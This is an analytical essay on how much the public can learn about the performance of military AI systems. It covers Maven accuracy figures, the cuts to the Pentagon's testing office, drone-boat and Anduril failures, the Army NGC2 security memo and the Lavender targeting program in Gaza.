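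The political pressure is to develop AI faster. A January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for development. According to GAO, the strategy also "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In the 2022 plan, the term had stood for trust and accuracy.

### Two accounts of Maven

In January 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general's office (DoD OIG) issued a report on Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for analysing imagery. *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* examined whether the Maven team and two Army offices had monitored Maven's contracts according to the purchasing rules. It covered three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University.

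The evaluators found that the offices had followed the rules. The Maven team had tracked its suppliers' work with reporting methods and metrics it had developed itself, but had never formally documented them. The evaluators warned that the monitoring might lapse as the programme grew and people left. The team produced the missing documents before the report was finished, and the evaluators closed the related recommendation. Defense One (2022) accurately reported the result as a documentation problem.

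The evaluators probably came close to information about how well the suppliers were performing. According to their report, contracts like these can include a surveillance plan, which sets an acceptable level of quality and a way to check whether the supplier has met it. The head of the Maven team was also the technical monitor for every contract and oversaw the suppliers' work from day to day. Yet neither the published summary nor the main finding gives an accuracy figure. The full report was restricted to federal employees and contractors, and the version released to the public on 10 January has many passages removed.

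The accuracy figures came out two years later, in a Bloomberg article by the journalist Katrina Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* summarised it on 29 February 2024. Manson's article opened with a 2020 exercise in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank from satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system passed it to a rocket launcher. She recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that she began her reporting in about 2023, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, proud of its work with Maven, chose to give her an unclassified demonstration.

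Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the analysts were working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It attributes some of the errors to Maven's training data, which contained a lot of desert, and reports that the success rate dropped in other settings. The Air Force found the same kind of brittleness in its missile-recognition program.

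The Pentagon had exempted these details from release under the Freedom of Information Act in 2018. A reporter with no legal right to the records published information about accuracy. The auditor had that right but published nothing on accuracy, because it had asked a different question. It would also have needed the department's consent to publish a protected figure.

The figures are still hard to interpret. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. A program that marks 60 of them and nothing else has missed 40 targets. Another program might mark 100 objects, of which only 60 are tanks, and put 40 wrong objects on a list of possible targets. Someone could call either program 60% accurate, but the second is far more dangerous to civilians. The accounts that followed Bloomberg's article omit which kind of error Maven made more often. They also omit when the tests took place, so nobody outside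 can calculate the lag.

The accuracy figures are also old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by a Washington research institute, reports that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. This is plausible, but the explainer gives no newer accuracy figure. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has added language models to Maven, extended it across the armed services and used it to help strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered the CDAO to take over all responsibility for Maven within 30 days. A month earlier, three of the ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were filled.

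The inspector general had also examined the CDAO, nine months after Bloomberg's article. DoD OIG's evaluation (2024) found that the CDAO was late with both a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy and a policy on AI. Other parts of the Pentagon were therefore unsure what the CDAO was responsible for, and it was unclear how its work differed from the chief information officer's. By the time the report came out, the Pentagon had approved the plan and was revising its guidance.

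Robert Storch, then the inspector general, called the evaluation "an important first step" and expected his office to do more work on AI. President Trump dismissed him two months later. DoD OIG said the evaluation's objective included the CDAO's purchase and development of AI products. The evaluation could in principle have covered how well those products worked, but the findings Storch announced were about plans and policies.

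### How the testing office works

DOT&E is the examiner best placed to find out whether a weapon works, but it doesn't usually run the tests. The armed services test their own weapons and write the first evaluations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, described the office's role. Before a trial, DOT&E reviews repeated drafts of the test plan with the people running the programme to make sure nothing important is missing. It then checks that the testers followed the plan and that their data support their conclusions. It also writes its own assessment, which may contradict the service's.

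For an AI system, the work on the test plan may matter most. A tester who wanted a good result, or who didn't think about viewing angles, could have left out the overhead data on which the Air Force's missile-recognition program failed. An outsider who reads the plan before the test can ask for such data.

DOT&E has little power to stop a service from doing something foolish, but it can tell Congress. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, described the office to the magazine as "the hammer" that makes services test thoroughly. He said the press picks up its annual report, and then Congress pays attention.

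The report summarises each year's operational tests, in which troops use a weapon in realistic conditions, and its live-fire tests, which measure how much damage a weapon does or can survive. When the report contains classified or controlled findings, the law requires the director to give Congress a second version without that material at the same time, and the public has usually been able to read this version. It can disclose that a system has a serious shortcoming while leaving out details that an enemy could use. That is often enough to understand a problem such as a jammed gun, but understanding the failure of a target-recognition program may require the error rate and the conditions that cause errors, which officials may want to protect.

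### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink immediately. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the order by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contracts for 100 to 200 outside experts.

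The Pentagon later restored some of the posts. GAO counted the civilian positions that DOT&E was authorised to fill:

| Area of work | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
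| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, cyber assessment had regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare was still down by about three-quarters. Over the same period, the number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the order and, if the number of programmes stayed at 173, just under four in January 2026. The increase is modest, but the ratio excludes contractors and doesn't show whether the remaining staff understood the weapons they took over.

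Between January and June 2026, GAO examined the effects of the reorganisation. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told its auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They could not access test data for about two months because the reorganisation had interrupted a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that stored the data. They also had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes. The officers thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

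Documentation matters especially to people outside the Pentagon. Soldiers may well discover a weapon's fault by using it, but if no examiner has written it down, it will not appear in an annual report, members of Congress will not know to ask about it, and a Freedom of Information Act request will produce no record of it.

Much of GAO's evidence is the opinion of officers who had lost colleagues and had good reason to want more staff. The published summary gives no example of a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. GAO also found that several factors, not only staff shortages, had contributed to the shorter list. The loss of access to data and rooms is harder to dispute.

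### Programmes that no law obliges it to cover

The law requires DOT&E to oversee the largest weapons purchases, which the Pentagon calls major defence acquisition programmes. Its duty to oversee other programmes is much less clear. A growing number use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that bypasses some of the traditional steps, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these middle-tier programmes. In February 2026 about 110 of them were active, and 15 were on DOT&E's oversight list.

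Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the faster route to avoid certain tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so. But a commander who wants new software within months has good reasons to choose the faster route, which involves less outside testing, even without intending to avoid tests.

New AI may often fall outside the mandatory group. The missile-recognition program, for example, was an experiment. Maven began in 2017 but became a program of record, with its own formal place in the Pentagon's budget, only after the order of March 2026. By then, soldiers across the armed forces were already using it. A law that ties oversight to formal status may therefore not apply until years after a system enters use.

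GAO gave Congress three things to consider. Lawmakers could explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes and others outside the mandatory group, such as classified ones. They could look at whether the director has enough authority to decide how many staff and senior leaders the office needs. They could also arrange for the Pentagon to keep its own store of digital test data, so that examiners would not lose access again when a contract ends, and give DOT&E more secure rooms. The first would do most for AI, because it would settle whether anyone independent must examine fast or secret projects.

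### The argument over the cuts

The Pentagon argued that DOT&E duplicated the services' own work. It said the reorganisation would return the office to the oversight role Congress had intended, place more trust in the services, and get weapons to troops faster. Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year.

Two former officials partly agreed. A former senior defence official told Defense One that the services have robust testing organisations of their own, so a smaller DOT&E was unlikely to make equipment less safe. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* adds that the official would have worried more about a change in testing standards, which the order did not appear to make. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense".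 He found its work valuable but burdensome.

Zacharias thought the office would "unquestionably fail". He and another former official suspected that the real aim was to speed up programmes such as Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, by reducing the number of people who might find fault with them. "No testers, no failures," he said. Neither offered direct evidence of this motive. LaPlante objected that the people who build a weapon or manage its purchase are not the best people to judge whether the test was fair.

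The former official who spoke to Defense One may be right about safety, but the public could still lose a great deal of information. A service can find a fault through its own tests and fix it without telling anyone outside. DOT&E gave Congress a second opinion, part of which reached the newspapers. Kendall saw a case for a smaller office, but he also said that Congress regards it as an honest broker and would probably resist losing it.

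Congress partly resisted the cuts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had never supplied an analysis to justify the cuts. They put the reduction at 126 civilian posts to 30, but the figure of 126 does not match GAO's table.

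### Reports that the law requires

The letter also raised DOT&E's more recent removal of links from its website. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, and at some point it also removed those to its lists of programmes. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) described the lawmakers' demand for an explanation. The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security.

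All of these reports were unclassified and had been available to download for years, so a foreign intelligence service presumably has copies. The Pentagon's concern would make more sense for new reports. An analyst or an AI can combine many small unclassified facts to work out a weapon's weaknesses, and a complete archive makes that easier. But the removal was also not thorough enough to prevent this. On 17 August, anyone who knew the addresses could still get the files from the same website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, or POGO (2026), a watchdog group that has published its own copies.

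POGO believes that the removal breaks the law. One statute requires an unclassified version of the annual report. Another, as POGO reads it, requires the Pentagon to publish the reports that it must send to Congress. POGO has saved copies of the past reports. Whether the Pentagon posts the next one matters more, because outside groups cannot copy a report that was never posted.

Congress requires many other reports from the Pentagon, and officials have begun to write some of them with AI. Since December 2025 the department has offered its staff commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and the CDAO's superior, said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that users had increased from 80,000 to 1.5 million by June 2026. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), which covered his remarks,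 also quotes him on his required annual report to Congress. He said he would load the papers into the system and have it write a draft in five hours, instead of the 200 his staff would need.

Speed has some value, because late documents were the inspector general's main complaint about the CDAO in 2024, and a report that arrives on time is more useful to a committee than a polished one that arrives after the vote. But staff do not spend all of the 200 hours typing. They also read test results and call programme offices, and may find a problem that no summary mentions. They are less likely to find it by checking a finished draft for five hours, and the draft can only reflect the papers that somebody chose to load. According to the article, it is unclear how the Pentagon checks such drafts for accuracy.

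In April 2026, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said he had told a short-staffed team with a mandated report to write to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". A week later, he said, the team called the result its best report in five years. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, which credits the story to the trade publication DefenseScoop, notes that nobody identified the report. Its readers in Congress may therefore not know that it was written with GenAI.mil.

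## Leaked documents on drone boats and an Army network, 2025

Auditors have published very little about how particular military AI systems perform, but in 2025 journalists obtained videos, test summaries and an internal memo about failures that the Pentagon had not announced. The systems included self-steering boats, small aircraft and a network meant to connect a whole Army division. Many of the stories involved Anduril, a Californian arms company whose Lattice software links sensors and weapons and can steer unmanned vehicles.

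### Drone boats in May, June and July

The Navy wanted small boats that could operate in groups without a person steering each one. One model, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), is a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril wrote software to steer it. The Pentagon was in a hurry because its Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025.

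In May the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Stopping may be the safest response to a faulty command, but drifting boats are obstacles, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. The Wall Street Journal first reported the failure on 27 November. Its evidence was a routine Navy follow-up report, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, in which four sailors complained of safety violations and "misguidances" by Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy replied that it had handled the exercise safely, which may be true, but the sailors were warning about future harm.

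On 23 June a drone boat under tow in a Californian harbour capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (2025) reported the accident on 1 July, after anonymous sources described it to the trade publication's reporter. A Navy command confirmed the accident and said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine. It did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, and it declined to confirm that the drone was a GARC.

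In August a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed to the accident. Katrina Manson, who had reported Maven's accuracy figures, gave a much fuller account in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. According to the excerpt in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), the boat was running L3Harris's software, with its engine in neutral and its autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it could not do while tied to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized. Then it turned back and sped towards the towboat, and another captain had to steer his boat between the drone and the man in the water.

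Safety investigators blamed the operator's mistake. Although the episode would have looked to a witness like an AI attacking its operators, most of it was therefore a program following its rules in a situation nobody had intended. The exception is the drone's turn back towards the towboat, which Manson writes is still unexplained. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Drone boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode.

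In July another test off California ended in a collision. A boat made by Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and published the story on 20 August. Two sources verified the footage. Reuters also compared the coastline with terrain imagery and checked the hull and its marking, GARC-096, against file pictures. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* separately identified the two models by eye. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The video is good evidence of the collision, but it cannot show why the first boat stalled or why the second failed to avoid it.

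Reuters also learned from two people that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not explain the accidents or the pause.

### Anduril's aircraft

In the same week as the Journal's article, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* used an Air Force test summary to describe two failures of the Altius, a winged drone that can carry explosives. Earlier in November, an Altius released from an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test shortly afterwards. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed only that the demonstration had taken place. The Pentagon announced a further purchase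 of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the demonstration.

Ukrainian users had complained about two Anduril drones. Soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found that the Altius crashed and missed its targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using it in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Reuters' four sources on the war in Ukraine were describing the Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter that struggled with Russian jamming. Anduril answered that "everyone was having problems" with jamming and that an updated model had fixed the earlier faults. Britain, which had bought Altius drones for Ukraine more recently, said that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. The SBU and the Navy may both be right, since they received their drones at different times and may have used them differently. Ukraine's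 armed forces would not say which account was right, because the country's secrecy laws cover the performance of weapons.

Some of the reported failures had little to do with AI. A Ghost X that spun out of control near soldiers in Germany in January 2025 had a rotor fault, according to Anduril, and a mechanical problem damaged the engine of its Fury jet. Reuters gave no cause for the Altius crashes. Even so, OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in an official tracker of AI incidents, classifies the crashes as AI incidents because the drones are AI systems. The tracker relies on press articles, so it adds no evidence about the cause. Anyone who uses its entries to count military AI failures will therefore include some mechanical faults.

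### The argument that test failures are normal

After Reuters asked Anduril for comment, the company published a blog post saying "We do fail … a lot," which The Daily Upside quotes in *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril argued that engineers test a weapon to find out where it breaks, and that failures are an unavoidable part of improving it. A spokeswoman, Shannon Prior, called the reported incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Madeline Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, argued in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield. She recalled that the United States tested weapons to failure during the Cold War and built better ones faster than the Soviet Union did.

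This is a strong argument about prototypes, because a company whose prototypes never fail is probably testing them too gently. Hostile headlines could also do harm if they led engineers to choose easier tests or sailors to write less candid reports.

This argument is weaker when the product is already on sale. Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine, so buyers could reasonably expect it to fly. The argument also doesn't address the four sailors' complaint, which was about safety violations and the company's guidance to the Navy. Anduril's numbers add little support, because Prior did not say how the 2,000 hours of flights had turned out. Her figures are consistent with two crashes in 400 flights, which would be unremarkable, or with 100, which would be alarming. Reuters could not find out how many Altius tests had failed.

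The Journal reported that an August test of Anduril's Anvil, which intercepts other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, dismissed the fire as covering 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). That percentage would make the site 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon. Somebody may have mistaken the fraction 0.0002 for a percentage, since the fraction would imply a more believable 110,000 acres. Luckey also made a more useful comparison with Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California that has over 200 fires a year with mature weapons.

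### The Army memo of September 2025

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's planned battlefield network. It is supposed to bring data from soldiers, vehicles and sensors into one place, where commanders can use many applications, some of them AI, to plan and fight. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners.

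On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters who was responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo on its security. According to Collins (2025) in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported on it on 1 October. Two days later a Reuters article, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), brought the story to a much larger audience.

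Chiulli had found that anyone with an account could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job. A network normally limits users to what they need, so that a stolen tablet or a disloyal soldier can expose only part of it. The prototype also kept no log of what users did, and it ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as a very high risk. The memo also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

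The missing log matters most for learning about later failures. A log is a dated list of who opened, changed or sent each piece of data. If the network shows a friendly vehicle as an enemy one and the artillery fires on it, a soldier may have typed the wrong position, an AI program may have misread an image, or an intruder may have altered the entry. Each of these would put the same wrong symbol on the screen, so investigators need a log to trace the entry back to its origin. Otherwise, they have to rely on what people remember. Open access makes the origin even harder to find, because any user could have made the change.

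Nobody can create a missing log afterwards, so even an auditor with full legal access or an insider willing to leak would have no log to work from. The Army had this problem in 1991, when its Patriot crews in the Gulf did not connect recorders.

Stone's article does not mention any break-in, but by Chiulli's account the Army might not have noticed one.

### The replies to the memo

The Army argued that the memo showed that its process worked. Chiulli's office had examined an early prototype, found its weaknesses and told the people who could fix them before the Army expanded testing to a whole division. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. An exercise on 15 September went ahead without delay, according to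 dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". This is plausible, since the memo was four weeks old when Reuters reported on it and developers can change software daily. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This could be true despite the reported flaws in other companies' applications, but it doesn't establish who was responsible for the missing access limits and logs.

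Garciga's answer is also incomplete. He counted the applications that still had vulnerabilities, which does not show whether the network had begun to log its users. Stone cites no later assessment that confirms the fixes.

### What a reader could check

The evidence behind these stories varies a good deal, as does the lag before anyone published them:

| Failure or finding | Main evidence | What officials confirmed | Lag |
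|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash in Germany, January 2025 | Video on a veteran's Instagram account | That crashes can occur in such experiments | About two weeks at most |
| Lattice boats idle, May 2025 | Navy follow-up report | The exercise, which the Navy called safe | About six months |
| Towboat capsizes, 23 June 2025 | Anonymous sources | The accident and an "inadvertent command" | Eight days |
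| Two drone boats collide, July 2025 | Videos and anonymous sources | Nothing | Three to seven weeks |
| Security flaws in NGC2, 5 September 2025 | Internal memo | The flaws, most of them already fixed | 26 days |
| Altius crashes in Florida, November 2025 | Air Force test summary | That the demonstration took place | Under four weeks |

The videos are the easiest evidence to check, because anyone can compare a coastline or a hull with other pictures. For the documents, readers depend on the journalists who saw them and the short passages they chose to quote. The NGC2 memo is the best corroborated of the documents, since two news organisations saw it and the Army discussed its contents.

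The public heard about the capsizing within eight days, but news of the May exercise took six months to emerge. After the capsizing, the Navy called in the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol, so people outside the test knew that something had gone wrong. In May the Navy cleaned up by itself. News of a failure probably reaches the public faster when the armed forces need outside help, which they rarely do when the failure is in software.

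None of the leaks gives a failure rate, and an insider with a grievance will seldom send a journalist the summary of a successful test. A more complete check would require access to all the test results.

GAO had that opportunity with NGC2. Its report, *Army Modernization* (2026), appeared in August after a 19-month audit in which staff reviewed test results and interviewed officials. The report covers the schedule and the cost, for which GAO found that the Army had no adequate long-term estimates. It does not discuss Chiulli's memo or whether the network now logs its users. It says the Army rated the prototypes as having low technical risk, but this need not contradict Chiulli, because a system can be easy to build but insecure. GAO also describes how the Army's own test command, which is separate from DOT&E, evaluated an exercise held in January and February 2026. The evaluators reported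 good progress but left a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later tests.

### Both stories in 2026

In July 2026 the Army let reporters watch it test NGC2 with about 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert. Equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, told reporters that some failures were "good", because the Army could then abandon whatever did not work. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) drew on four days at the exercise and conversations with dozens of soldiers, who also complained of lost connections and applications that did not display all the data they needed. The Army was much more open than it had been in 2025. However, reporters can see a hot antenna or ask a soldier about a frozen screen, but they cannot see whether a log is missing.

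Officers told a small group of invited reporters that every application now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before it joins the network, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). They also said that in recent testing, monitoring tools had detected one application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it. Axios does not report what investigators concluded. The officers' account is the best public evidence that the Army has dealt with the unassessed applications, but it comes from the people responsible for the network, and monitoring applications is different from recording what users do.

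The Army had meanwhile committed itself to Anduril. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a December 2025 draft of the annual defence bill would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until Congress had proof that the system worked. That month the division testing NGC2 met 11 of its 13 critical objectives in an exercise, and its commander openly said that some software was not ready. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. In June it chose the company over Lockheed Martin to lead NGC2's common data layer, which supplies information to all the applications. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) justified the choice with ten months of exercises, including one in which soldiers fought through simulated cyberattacks, but it does not report how well the network withstood them.

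In October, the Army awarded Anduril a further contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend NGC2 to I Corps, which commands Army divisions in the Pacific. Anduril announced the contract, and an Army spokesperson had nothing to add, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). The awards are not evidence that the Army ignored the memo, because officials had seen the network in use for months and may have had good reasons to think that Anduril had fixed it. The security assessments behind that judgement are not public.

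In June, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a Saronic boat had rescued the crew of a helicopter that came down at sea. In July, the Navy confirmed that it had used a GARC in a live-fire exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). These successes count in the boats' favour, but neither they nor the accidents of 2025 show how often the boats fail. Some members of Congress remained doubtful, and a House committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would restrict deliveries of unmanned boats until the Navy had a strategy for using them, according to Defense Daily.

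### Whether investors help

Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day Reuters published its story about the memo. Stone wrote in an early version that Palantir and Anduril did not comment, but both had replied by the final version. They might have answered anyway, but the falling share price gave Palantir a good reason to do so quickly. Anduril was not listed, but it was valued at $30.5 billion and Luckey had said that it would go public. Investors had reason to care whether its weapons worked, which gave Reuters and the Journal reason to spend months finding out. Anduril was more forthcoming in its blog post on its test problems than the Air Force was in anything it said about the Altius.

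However, investors' interest in a failure is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Anduril led the NGC2 prototype, but Palantir's shares fell because Palantir was the partner whose stock was publicly traded. Investors also care about a failure mainly when it threatens sales, and Anduril's NGC2 contracts grew after the leak. A company preparing to sell shares may have more reason to keep its staff quiet. Many military programs also have no well-known company behind them. Investors cannot press the maker of the Air Force's missile-recognition program, for example, without knowing its name.

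## Soldiers' accounts from Gaza and a United Nations report from Libya

Most of what the public knows about Anduril's failures comes from leaked documents, but the fullest account of an Israeli targeting program came from soldiers who had used it. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine, a small outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program the army had used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The same day, about six months after the war had begun, the Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) called the program "previously undisclosed".

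### What the officers said about Lavender

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group. One officer, who described his role as a "rubber stamp", said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

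In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast recorded in late 2025, the reporter Yuval Abraham explained how Lavender worked. The program used machine learning to scan the records of more than two million people, nearly everyone in Gaza, and rated how likely each person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army then chose a threshold and treated everyone above it as a militant. The army usually bombed marked men in their homes, and another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted intelligence staff when the men entered them.

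According to Ynetnews, the army's intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that 90% were accurate, after which the army approved the program for extensive use. Unlike the published figures for Maven, this error rate indicates what kind of mistake the program made, which was marking the wrong people.

If the rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake, though the army did not bomb everyone on the list. This is a rough estimate because the rate depends on the threshold, and a lower threshold adds people the program rated less likely to be militants. The public accounts don't give the threshold the army used for its sample or explain how the checkers decided who was a militant.

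The 20-second check could not have corrected many of these mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

Lavender may not have failed in the sense of doing something its users did not expect. The army had measured an error rate of one in ten and accepted it. A system for reporting malfunctions might therefore have recorded nothing, even if thousands of people were wrongly on the list. The officers mainly disclosed a decision about how much error to tolerate and how little to check.

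### How far to believe them

All six officers are anonymous, so readers have to trust Abraham's judgement of them. He says that when he has no documents, he wants at least three sources for a claim and has sometimes had 12. He finds most of his sources himself, by asking one person to introduce him to the next. Military service is compulsory for most Israelis, so he has many people to ask.

His sources tend to be of two kinds, according to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*. Some feel guilty about what they took part in and want other Israelis to know, while others see nothing wrong with it and talk freely. If both kinds describe the same procedure, that is better evidence than agreement among six critics, because people who approve of the procedure have no reason to make it sound worse. But readers can't tell how many of the six sources belonged to each group.

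Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed another of his findings, that the army had allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But outside organisations cannot run the software or see the sample. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

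### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent the Guardian a long statement, which the IDF also put on its own website. It contradicts the officers on some points and ignores others:

| Point | The officers' account | The military's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates how likely a person is to be a militant | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
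| Status of the people in it | The army treated those above the threshold as targets | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
| Checks | About 20 seconds, mainly on the target's sex | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths | Up to 20 allowed for a junior militant | A separate assessment for each target |
| Number marked | As many as 37,000 | Not addressed |
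| Error rate | About 10% | Not addressed |

The military and Abraham's sources disagree most sharply about prediction. The military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but Abraham's sources described such a system. The two sides may be using different words for the same software, since a database can also contain a score for each person. Still, a score that estimates whether someone is a militant is a prediction, whatever the military calls the program that stores it.

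The military's statement and the officers' accounts of checks and civilian deaths conflict less than they seem to, because the statement mostly describes what the military's directives and procedures require, while the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. To refute the officers, the military would have had to publish evidence of what happened in practice, such as how long analysts took over each target or how many of Lavender's suggestions they rejected.

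Despite the angry tone of the dispute, the two sides agree on several points. Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. It also accepts that software helps analysts find targets, and it defends using unguided bombs as standard practice in developed armies.

### The military censor

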